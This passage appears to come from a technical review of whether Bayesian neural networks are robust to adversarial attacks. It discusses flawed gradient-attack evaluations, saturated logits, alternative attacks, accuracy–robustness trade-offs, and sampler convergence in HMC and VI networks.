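A random shift of $\pm\epsilon$ is one of the changes the attacker is allowed to make. If it causes an error, the network isn't robust on that image, even if PGD fails to find an error. Accuracy under the best possible attack therefore can't exceed accuracy under random noise. For the HMC network on MNIST, this limit is 85.0%, twelve percentage points below the reported accuracy under PGD. For the VI network on Fashion MNIST, it is 74.4%, compared with a reported 91.6%.

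These limits do not depend on corrected code, and they apply at the original $\epsilon$. The true values are probably much lower, because random noise is an inefficient attack. In the earlier calculation with 700 dead inputs, an informed choice of signs was about 21 times as effective as a random one. An attack that does worse than noise is faulty or has no usable gradient, and either way its failure does not show that the network is robust.

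### New networks on three datasets

Feng and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, also trained BNNs with four inference methods and compared them with point-estimate networks of the same design. For the small convolutional networks, the percentages of correctly classified images were:

| Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion MNIST, clean | Fashion MNIST, FGSM | Fashion MNIST, PGD |
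|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 21.44 | 0.57 | 92.33 | 32.79 | 6.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 | 10.19 | 0.52 | 93.04 | 18.45 | 5.37 |
| Mean-field VI | 99.21 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 92.58 | 13.95 | 5.50 |
| Function-space VI | 99.27 | 41.94 | 0.60 | 92.58 | 23.93 | 5.45 |
| Point-estimate | 99.34 | 37.18 | 1.10 | 92.27 | 34.73 | 8.02 |

No BNN withstood PGD much better than the point-estimate network on either dataset. The CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier that is too large for HMC. Its accuracy after PGD was 4.23% with Monte Carlo dropout, 5.25% with mean-field VI and 5.18% with function-space VI, compared with 4.74% for the point-estimate network. On MNIST, ResNet-18 with Monte Carlo dropout seems to be an exception, at 5.20% against less than 0.4% for the others. This is probably a misprint, because the FGSM figure for the same network is identical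 to that of the small convolutional network, which scored 0.52% after PGD.

The details of the HMC networks are not entirely consistent either. The appendix describes HMC training only for MNIST and gives a test accuracy of about 96%, not 99.26%. The discrepancy does not affect the main result, because PGD broke the HMC networks in both MNIST tests.

FGSM and PGD give very different results. On MNIST, mean-field VI kept 2.60% accuracy after FGSM and function-space VI kept 41.94%, although their clean accuracies differ by only 0.06 percentage points. PGD broke both almost completely. In the re-evaluation of the 2020 networks, FGSM made VI look far more robust than HMC, while PGD put HMC slightly ahead. So FGSM can't reliably rank BNNs by robustness, even with the code corrected. This matters for the claimed link between robustness and accuracy, because Carbone and colleagues relied on FGSM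 when they compared more than 1,000 networks.

On Fashion MNIST, the more accurate networks in the table were slightly less robust to PGD. Monte Carlo dropout had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy, and the point-estimate network had the reverse. Five networks, each trained with a different method, are too few to establish a trend, and their robust accuracies are within three percentage points of each other.

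### Smaller perturbations

An attack strong enough to break every network can hide differences in their robustness. Suppose one network withstands changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and another withstands up to 0.15. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, both have a robust accuracy of zero.

Feng and colleagues therefore also ran PGD at several smaller perturbation sizes on all three datasets. For each method, they varied the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and number of training epochs, and plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy they obtained. At small perturbations, robust accuracy depended heavily on these choices and the random seed. They found no marked advantage for BNNs over point-estimate networks at any perturbation size.

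This answers the objection for the two kinds of VI, the only Bayesian methods in the plots. HMC is missing, and the original teams reported the greatest robustness and the positive correlation with accuracy for that method. HMC may therefore still have a modest advantage at $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST.

The wide ranges also make small advantages hard to interpret. If changing the learning rate can affect robust accuracy as much as changing the inference method, a single BNN beating a single ordinary network is weak evidence that Bayesian inference improves robustness. Stronger evidence would require tuning both kinds of network equally and training several of each.

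### Could confidence explain the correlation with accuracy?

The zero gradients suggest that networks with high accuracy may have looked robust in the large comparison of 2020 because FGSM failed on more of their images, even if they were as fragile as the rest. A well-fitted network tends to have large margins on most images. If those margins are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, FGSM leaves the images unchanged, and the softmax difference is also zero.

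This could also help explain why HMC and ordinary networks showed opposite trends. At moderate confidence, larger logits increase the softmax difference, so a more confident network looks less robust. Once the logits are large enough to make the computed gradient zero, the softmax difference falls to zero. The opposite trends would appear if ordinary networks had moderate logits and HMC networks had very large ones.

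Bayesian networks can easily have logits of that size. Suppose every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The average squared pixel value in MNIST is about 0.11, so the input to a hidden unit has a variance of about $784 \times 0.11 \approx 86$. ReLU halves the mean square, and a logit sums the contributions of $H$ hidden units, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{43H}$. That is about 74 for 128 units and 148 for 512. Training will change these values, but a Gaussian prior this wide does little to shrink them. The growth with $H$ is another possible reason why wider HMC networks looked more robust.

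Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis, and some evidence is against it. The same attack code produced a mostly negative trend for VI networks, although the corrected attack also succeeded against a VI network that had looked robust. For the hypothesis to hold, saturation would have to be less common, or less closely tied to accuracy, among the VI networks in the large comparison.

A direct test would repeat the comparison on the same networks with PGD, a loss computed from the logits, and one $\epsilon$ for all methods. It should also record the share of images with a zero gradient for each network. If saturation caused the correlation, this share should rise with accuracy in the original attacks, and the correlation should disappear under the corrected attacks. If the correlation remained, the saturation hypothesis would be wrong or at best incomplete.

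A check that needs less compute uses only ordinary networks, multiplying all their logits by 100 and running the original FGSM code. This doesn't change their predictions or clean accuracy, so if they look robust only after scaling, the apparent robustness comes from the size of the logits. If the more accurate networks also gain the most apparent robustness, saturation can produce the correlation without any Bayesian averaging.

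Rescaling the logits also distinguishes saturation from the cancellation in the theorem. In the reflection argument, two networks have the same outputs on the subspace and opposite gradients orthogonal to it. Both properties remain true after dividing all logits by 100. Rescaling therefore restores a gradient hidden by saturation, but not one cancelled by averaging over the posterior. The corrected attacks worked after rescaling, so they must have found directions in which the gradients do not cancel. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that the theorem, which they accept for the infinite limit, does not explain the reported robustness.

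### Attacks that avoid the loss gradient

Two groups had found signs of the problem as early as 2020. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) tested attacks that do not use the BNN's own gradient, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion MNIST. It compared HMC with four inference methods that need less computation. Wicker and Laurenti also co-authored the 2020 paper with Carbone.

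Their most effective attack on HMC networks was a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate a set of random changes to the image, all within $\epsilon$.
2. Query the BNN on each changed image and compute the loss.
3. Draw random pairs of changes and keep the one with the higher loss from each pair.
4. Combine the winners with each other and randomly alter some of the results.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best change.

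On MNIST, HMC networks kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that PGD failed to break, so at least one HMC network has a robust accuracy below 60%. On Fashion MNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30% for HMC networks, while PGD was the best attack on most of the other networks.

This is the best available evidence about HMC on MNIST at the original perturbation size, and it shows that PGD greatly overstated the robustness of some networks. The true robust accuracy may be far lower still, because a genetic algorithm is a crude way to search a 784-dimensional space and a well-informed gradient attack should normally beat it.

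Yuan and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. They pointed out that HMC networks remained considerably more robust than ordinary networks are usually reported to be, and they took the weak PGD results as confirmation that the average gradient vanishes. But they compared a genetic attack on BNNs with published gradient attacks on ordinary networks, and they ran PGD for only five steps.

Two of their other results fit saturation well. ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, did about as poorly as PGD against HMC on MNIST. If every sampled network is extremely confident, the mean prediction is roughly the share of networks that predict the right class. That share stays constant under tiny changes and jumps when a network's predicted class changes. ZOO would estimate a slope of zero, while a genetic algorithm that makes larger changes can detect the jumps.

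The researchers also trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and attacked this substitute. The resulting images fooled the HMC networks more often than images made by running PGD on the BNN itself. An attacker who uses the real model should have the advantage, so this again suggests that PGD did worse because the model's gradients were unusable, not because adversarial examples were rare.

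In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional VI networks based on those of Carbone and colleagues. The probability $p$ of the right class often saturated at 1, which left no gradient for the attack to follow. They switched to a loss based on the difference between the logits of a wrong class and the right class. Its gradient has no factor of $p - 1$, so it does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

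They mainly proposed attacking a single network whose weights are the posterior means, then using the resulting images against the BNN. With FGSM on MNIST, this was about as effective as averaging over five posterior samples, and took 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On Fashion MNIST, it matched averaging over seven samples. PGD on the full BNN was generally stronger, but PGD on the mean-weight network worked less well because the changes to the images became too specific to that network.

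The success of this shortcut implies that many sampled networks share the single network's weaknesses, and shared weaknesses do not average out as the cancellation argument requires. Mean-field VI may make this overlap more likely because it draws its samples from around one central setting of the weights. The experiment included no HMC networks, so it does not show how much their weaknesses overlap.

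### Other evidence and the missing rerun

Arno Blaas's doctoral thesis, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2021), predates the re-evaluation by three years. According to Feng and colleagues, it compared a BNN trained by HMC with a deterministic network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and found no difference in robustness. They describe this as the first negative evidence in the literature. It is especially relevant because their own tests at small perturbations omit HMC.

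Feng et al. could not check every positive claim. Pang et al. and Uchendu et al. had released no code, so their reports of more robust BNNs remain neither confirmed nor refuted. However, Feng et al. did break Bayes by Backprop, one of the methods Pang et al. used.

The original teams do not appear to have published a reply, and no group seems to have repeated the large comparison of accuracy and robustness with corrected attacks. *Robust and Bayesian Machine Learning*, an undated web page from the University of Trieste AI Lab, the group behind the original work, reports that properly trained Bayesian methods are more robust and that "robustness correlates with training accuracy". The page may predate the re-evaluation. The published plots almost certainly show test accuracy, not training accuracy as the page states.

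### How to attack a BNN properly

Based on the faults they found, Feng and colleagues recommend that future tests compute the attack's loss on the average prediction, check that the code applies the softmax only once, and monitor the gradients throughout the attack. A gradient that falls to zero is a reason to change the loss or rescale the logits.

They also recommend keeping random components such as dropout switched on during the attack, since the real prediction uses them. Normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, should stay fixed, because otherwise the prediction for one image can depend on the other images in the same batch.

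If a network still looks robust, they advise increasing $\epsilon$ until the attack succeeds. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than always naming the most common class, which gives about 11% on MNIST. If accuracy stays well above this level at $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack has missed changes that would lower it further.

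When an attack fails this check, they suggest fixing the weights to posterior parameters or to a few samples and attacking the resulting deterministic network, much as Däubener and colleagues did. If PGD still fails, they recommend AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. They didn't need it for their own BNNs because PGD was enough.

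## Is the link between accuracy and robustness different in ordinary networks?

Accuracy and robustness rise together in some groups of ordinary networks and conflict in others. Bortolussi and colleagues report that robustness rises with accuracy among their HMC networks, and they present this as the reverse of what happens in ordinary networks. Even if corrected attacks confirmed that trend, it would not set HMC networks apart from ordinary ones.

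### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models ranged from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%. For each model, the team searched for the smallest change to an image that made the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class. With an iterated form of FGSM, they found

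$$\text{smallest change per pixel} \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

Halving the error rate therefore lowers the required change by 0.02. The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet.

But Su and colleagues fitted this line to only six of the 18 models, those on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on both accuracy and robustness. Along any such frontier, higher accuracy has to go with lower robustness, so choosing these models guaranteed that the line would show a tradeoff. Finding six models on the frontier is weak evidence for a real conflict, since if accuracy and robustness were unrelated, an average of only 3.5 of the 18 models would be on it.

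The other models fit the trend less well. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable, while AlexNet, with nearly the same accuracy, was the most robust. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more for robustness than size. When they measured the largest change to any pixel, deeper models within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families were slightly more robust. The deeper ResNets were also more accurate (77.8% with 152 layers, 75.6% with 50). So accuracy and robustness rose together within this family of ordinary networks, much as they reportedly did among HMC networks.

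### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim N(\eta y,\, 1)$$

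With $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak input matches the label 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.2$ can shift every weak input against the label. The average then has mean $-0.1y$, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

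Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has clean accuracy $1-\delta$ and the attacker has $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. In 5% of examples, $x_1$ has the wrong sign, and because the classifier's total error is 1%, it gets at most a fifth of these wrong. An attacker can take a positive example with the correct $x_1$ and shift its weak inputs until it looks exactly like a negative example with the wrong $x_1$. The classifier calls at least four in five of those negative, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples right. Examples with the correct $x_1$ make up 95% of the total, and 0.2 × 0.95 is 19%.

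The bound applies to every classifier, including a BNN's mean prediction. More training data would not help, because even the most accurate classifier possible is fragile in this example. Cancellation of the orthogonal gradient would not help either, because the attacker changes the weak inputs, which vary in the data. The example rules out a general law that more accurate BNNs are more robust, but it doesn't contradict the cancellation theorem.

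Tsipras and colleagues found a similar conflict on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier that used only features well correlated with the label was fairly robust. Adding less correlated features raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

### Well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this conflict is not inherent in real image data. They measured the distance between images as the largest difference in any pixel. On MNIST, the two closest training images of different digits were 0.737 apart, compared with a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.212 and the typical $\epsilon$ was 0.031.

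If all possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. It can choose the class that contains the nearest possible input, because a changed input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. The classes that Tsipras and colleagues use don't meet this condition, because Gaussians overlap.

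But the theorem requires separation between all possible examples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure it only in samples. The difference matters a lot in high dimensions. If someone drew 60,000 examples from the 900-input problem above, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, over 15 times the attacker's $\epsilon$, because two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one input. These data would easily pass the separation test, yet no accurate classifier for the problem is robust.

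Trained networks are better evidence. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on MNIST and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$. One training method penalised the input gradient. Another, TRADES, is a form of adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) that penalises the network if its output changes under attack.

| Network | Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | After PGD |
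|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Ordinary | 100.00 | 99.20 | 59.83 |
| Larger | Ordinary | 100.00 | 99.51 | 86.01 |
| Smaller | Gradient penalty | 99.99 | 99.29 | 91.03 |
| Larger | Gradient penalty | 99.99 | 99.55 | 93.71 |
| Smaller | TRADES, strongest setting | 97.50 | 97.54 | 93.68 |
| Larger | TRADES, strongest setting | 99.61 | 99.59 | 98.73 |

The larger network became robust without losing accuracy, so accuracy and robustness are compatible on MNIST at this perturbation size. The smaller network lost accuracy with TRADES, which suggests that the trade-off depends partly on the network's capacity.

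The first two rows bear directly on the claims about BNNs. With ordinary training, the more accurate network was also more robust, by 26 percentage points. Both networks had 100% training accuracy, so training accuracy could not have predicted this difference.

The larger network's 86.0% robust accuracy is also almost the same as the 86.4% that Bortolussi and colleagues reported for HMC after PGD at the same $\epsilon$. Their ordinary network kept only 33.4%, but it had a single fully connected hidden layer. The architectures and attacks differ too much to rank the methods, but high robust accuracy on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$ doesn't require Bayesian inference.

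### Adversarial training still costs accuracy on harder data

Much of the literature on the trade-off is about how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. The BNN papers instead plotted robustness against accuracy for ordinarily trained networks, to see whether the more accurate ones are more fragile.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy, while the strongest setting of TRADES, an adversarial training method, gave 84.46% and 48.58%. They attribute the lower clean accuracy to poor generalisation, since the TRADES network reached 98.93% on unattacked training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that robust classifiers are learnable but generalise poorly, and stresses the importance of the amount of training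 data.

However, more data does not always reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the MNIST training set was small but lowered it when they used the full set. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that adding hard training examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

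The size of the perturbation also matters. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives results for four architectures on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised robust accuracy from 41–57% to 74–78%. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points for three of the architectures and by 2.5 points for the fourth. Training at $\epsilon = 3$ lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 16 points. Here $\epsilon$ presumably limits the length of the whole change to the image, since a single pixel cannot change by 3.

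The same results show no clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness among the four ordinarily trained networks. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate and the most robust at $\epsilon = 0.25$, while VGG-16 was the second most accurate and the least robust.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as hard to handle. So on harder datasets, recent work has in some cases reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but has not eliminated it.

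Correlations across a collection of models depend heavily on which models it contains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) re-examined several published correlations. Robustness to attacks had a correlation of 0.65 with robustness to corrupted images in a pool of models similar to an earlier study's, but the correlation was no longer significant in a broad and diverse pool. The opposite trends for HMC and SGD could similarly come from the settings that each collection covered, even if Bayesian and ordinary networks don't differ fundamentally.

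### A deterministic model with the same cancellation

The cancellation theorem might still set BNNs apart, whatever the correlations show. But in regression, a deterministic model makes exactly the same predictions as the posterior mean of a GP, the infinite-width limit of a BNN. This model, kernel ridge regression, chooses the function $h$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - h(x_i)\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \|h\|_K^2$$

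The second term penalises complicated functions, and the kernel $K$ determines what counts as complicated. For any point $x$ on a linear data subspace and any direction $v$ orthogonal to it, the solution and its slope are

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = \big(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

$$v \cdot \nabla h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\; v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = 0$$

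The first line is the formula for the GP's posterior mean, and every term in the second line is zero for the reason given in the GP proof. In the two-weight model, kernel ridge regression with a very small penalty gives the weights (0.5, 0.5), the same as the posterior average. With the logistic loss for two classes, the coefficients change, but the solution is still a weighted sum of kernel values, so its orthogonal gradient is also zero.

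Kernel ridge regression has no posterior to sample, so it has none of the leftover gradient that comes from averaging a finite number of networks. The GP adds a variance for each prediction, but the mean prediction doesn't use it. If the zero orthogonal gradient were enough to make a regression model robust, kernel ridge regression would be as robust as the infinitely wide BNN.

### What random starting weights leave behind

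An ordinary network, by contrast, usually keeps an orthogonal gradient, because gradient descent leaves the orthogonal part of its first-layer weights at its random starting value. Besides the lower bound on this gradient, Melamed and colleagues prove an upper bound. If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation $\beta$, the length of the orthogonal gradient is, with high probability, at most

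$$\beta \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

where $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active and $\ell$ is the number of orthogonal dimensions. For 784 inputs, 700 orthogonal dimensions and half the units active, the usual starting weights give a bound of 0.94. Starting weights 40 times smaller reduce it to 0.024.

Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, has the same effect if training lasts long enough. With learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, it multiplies the orthogonal weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. If $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and each epoch has 600 steps, as with MNIST in batches of 100, the orthogonal weights take about 23 epochs to halve and more than 120 to shrink 40-fold. The SGD networks in the large comparison of accuracy and robustness trained for only 5 to 25 epochs, so much of their orthogonal gradient would have remained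 under mild weight decay.

Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks. The datasets were random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST reduced to its 32 directions of greatest variation. With smaller starting weights, PGD needed a larger change to fool the network, whether it was restricted to directions orthogonal to the data subspace or could use any direction. Attacks within the subspace were only slightly harder.

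If a network's first-layer weights have no orthogonal part, orthogonal changes to the input do not affect its output, whatever their size. This protection is stronger than what the theorem gives a BNN, because the mean prediction of a ReLU BNN can change once the input has left the subspace.

Real images vary a little in most directions, so training does change the corresponding weights, but slowly. In linear regression, gradient descent needs about 10,000 times as many steps to learn the weight of an input with variance 0.0001 as it does for an input with variance 1. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that this slow convergence makes networks vulnerable when the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes. They report better robustness with second-order optimisers, which adapt the step to the curvature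 of the loss in each direction. Batch-normalisation layers reduced the benefit.

Poor convergence can therefore make an ordinary network fragile, just as a sampler that hardly moves can harm a BNN. A collection that includes badly trained networks could show a positive correlation between accuracy and robustness, whether the networks are ordinary or Bayesian.

### A fair baseline for a BNN

Most of the BNN papers compare an average over many sampled networks with a single ordinary network, so they cannot separate the effect of Bayesian inference from the effect of averaging. When the data lie on a linear subspace, averaging ordinary networks with different starting weights also cancels the gradients orthogonal to it. What remains shrinks as one over the square root of the number of networks, as it does for independent posterior samples.

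In the regression on the line $x_1 = x_2$, for example, the SGD network with 512 hidden units had an average orthogonal gradient of 0.123. By this rule, an ensemble of 100 such networks would average about 0.012, compared with 0.013 for the BNN with $\sigma = 0.4$. The ensemble figure is calculated, and no published experiment appears to have measured the orthogonal gradient of an ensemble of separately trained networks.

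The argument against bootstrap ensembles does not fill this gap, because it concerns resampled data rather than different starting weights. In the 2020 test, PGD almost completely broke an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks, but this does not fill the gap either, because the test measured only robust accuracy and its figure for the BNN came from the faulty attack code.

The proper baseline for a BNN is an ensemble of ordinary networks with the same architecture, different starting weights and as many members as the BNN has posterior samples. The ensemble should have its own tuned weight decay, since the BNN's prior also restrains the weights. The same attack should target each model's mean prediction at the same $\epsilon$. The test should also include a single network with the same weight decay, to show how much of any protection comes from averaging. If the BNN is more robust than the ensemble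 at similar clean accuracy, that is evidence that the posterior itself helps.

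## How much depends on the prior and on how well the posterior is computed?

When an attack breaks a BNN, a defender can reply that the network was poorly trained. That could mean its accuracy was too low, its sampler had not converged, its predictions were far from those of the exact posterior, or its prior was unsuitable. A network can have one of these problems without the others. Of the four criteria, high accuracy is the least informative about cancellation.

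### High accuracy without the right posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, then measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced HMC's predictions. In the table, agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Distance is the total variation distance between the method's predicted probabilities and HMC's, averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one chain (an independent run of the sampler) with two others.

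| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 |
| Mean-field VI | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 |
| One ordinary network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 |

Stochastic-gradient HMC, which works on small batches of data, had almost exactly the same test accuracy as full HMC but was 5.5 points more accurate on corrupted images. Two BNNs with the same test accuracy can therefore behave quite differently on inputs unlike the training data. The ensemble, which many researchers don't count as Bayesian, was closer to HMC than mean-field VI was.

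The last column is also evidence against the claim that better inference improves robustness in general. HMC was the most accurate method on clean images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. However, corruptions differ from adversarial attacks in ways that matter here.

### Did the samplers converge?

Izmailov and colleagues recommend a path length of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior, so that successive samples are not nearly the same. For CIFAR-10 this length was 0.70 and required 70,248 small steps per sample. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 240.

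When Bortolussi and colleagues measured shrinking gradients on MNIST, they drew each posterior sample using 10 steps of 0.002, a path length of 0.02. For their main comparison of attacks, they used 20 steps of 0.025, a path length of 0.5. Their tables of settings don't list the prior variance, number of chains or burn-in, so we can't tell directly whether these paths were long enough.

A calculation for two plausible priors shows what is at stake. Take a weight that the training data don't affect, such as one attached to an always-black pixel. Its posterior is its prior, $N(0, \alpha^2)$. With small steps and a standard Gaussian push, HMC moves it from $w$ to

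$$w' = w \cos(\tau/\alpha) + \alpha z \sin(\tau/\alpha), \qquad z \sim N(0,1)$$

where $\tau$ is the path length. The correlation between successive samples is therefore $\cos(\tau/\alpha)$, which is zero at the recommended length.

| Prior standard deviation | Path length | Samples | Correlation | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 500 | 0.9998 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.88 | 16 |
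| 1/28 | 0.02 | 500 | 0.85 | 41 |
| 1/28 | 0.5 | 250 | small | around 250 |

In the first row, the weight barely moves from its starting value during the whole run. The BNN's 500 samples are then nearly identical in the directions that the data do not constrain, so their orthogonal gradients cannot cancel.

Measuring accuracy would not reveal this. Weights that the data tightly constrain have a narrow posterior, which the sampler can cross even on a short path. The sampler is slowest to explore the wide directions, which cancellation depends on.

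The usual convergence check, $\hat R$, can also miss the problem. It compares the variance of samples pooled from several chains with the average variance within a chain, and a value near 1 means that the chains cover the same region. Izmailov and colleagues found $\hat R$ below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a text dataset, but $\hat R$ was very large for some individual weights. They conclude that HMC explores predictions well and weights less well.

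Those predictions were for ordinary test images, which barely activate the free directions. For a claim about robustness, $\hat R$ should be computed for the input gradients or for predictions on slightly perturbed images. Computing $\hat R$ requires at least two chains, although a second chain improved accuracy only modestly for the same amount of computation.

No check can prove that a sampler has converged, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, because the sampler may never find a region that holds most of the probability. Defenders of the claim can therefore answer any successful attack by saying that the sampler had not converged. To make the claim testable, they would have to name the check in advance and accept the results of attacks on networks that pass it.

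The evidence against robustness is also limited, because Feng and colleagues analyzed HMC only on a convolutional network with about 100,000 parameters and left larger HMC networks as an open question. Few groups could repeat the CIFAR-10 run above, which needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. But Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues planned to release their samples, and attacking those would extend the test without new sampling.

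### What mean-field VI gets wrong

Mean-field VI uses independent Gaussians, so it can badly understate the spread in directions that mix several weights. Suppose the observation $f(1,1) = 1$ in the two-weight model has noise of standard deviation 0.1. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 1 in the perpendicular direction. Independent Gaussians can't be narrow in one diagonal direction and wide in the other, so the best mean-field fit has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both.

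But narrowness alone does not prevent cancellation, which depends on where the distribution has its centre:

| Distribution over weights | Average orthogonal gradient | Spread of the orthogonal gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | 1.0 |
| Best mean-field fit | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean-field fit centred on a network with gradient 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With few samples, the gradients cancel better under the best fit because each sampled network has a smaller gradient before averaging. But if training stops while the centre is still off to one side, as in the last row, averaging more samples only brings the BNN closer to the fragile network at that centre.

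Training with variational inference (VI) could easily end before the mean weights lose their component orthogonal to the data. When the data lie on a linear subspace, this component doesn't affect the fit. Only the Kullback–Leibler term pulls it towards zero, and that pull is weak compared with that of 60,000 images. The VI networks in the 2022 attack comparison trained for 15 epochs in batches of 128 at a learning rate of 0.001. With plain gradient descent, the orthogonal component would shrink by only about 9% in that time if the prior variance were 1/784, and would hardly change if it were 1. An adaptive optimiser could shrink it faster.

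Even at the optimum, a nonlinear network may have a nonzero average gradient, because independent Gaussians with unequal spreads lack the exact posterior's reflection symmetry. So poor inference is a reasonable explanation for the mostly negative trend among VI networks in the thousand-network comparison. One could test this by measuring the orthogonal gradient at the mean weights and checking whether it falls with longer training.

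### The same weights cancel gradients and add noise

Cancellation requires the posterior to stay wide in directions that the data do not cover. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al.) shows that this width also makes BNNs vulnerable to corrupted images.

Their result for always-black pixels is a special case of a more general one. Suppose all training inputs lie in a hyperplane, and the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. Then, in the direction orthogonal to the hyperplane, the posterior of each hidden unit's weights is exactly the prior. A corruption in this direction adds noise to the BNN but does not affect the MAP solution, the network at the peak of the posterior.

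Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST by adding noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise, but the BNN was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a BNN trained with HMC was over five points more accurate than a MAP network, but at the highest level of pixelation its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the MAP network.

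These findings concern changes of a different size from those in the cancellation theorem, so they don't contradict it, although they appear to. Averaging removes the first-order effect of a small step but leaves a second-order effect, which raises a ReLU unit's average output in the same way that brightening a black pixel does.

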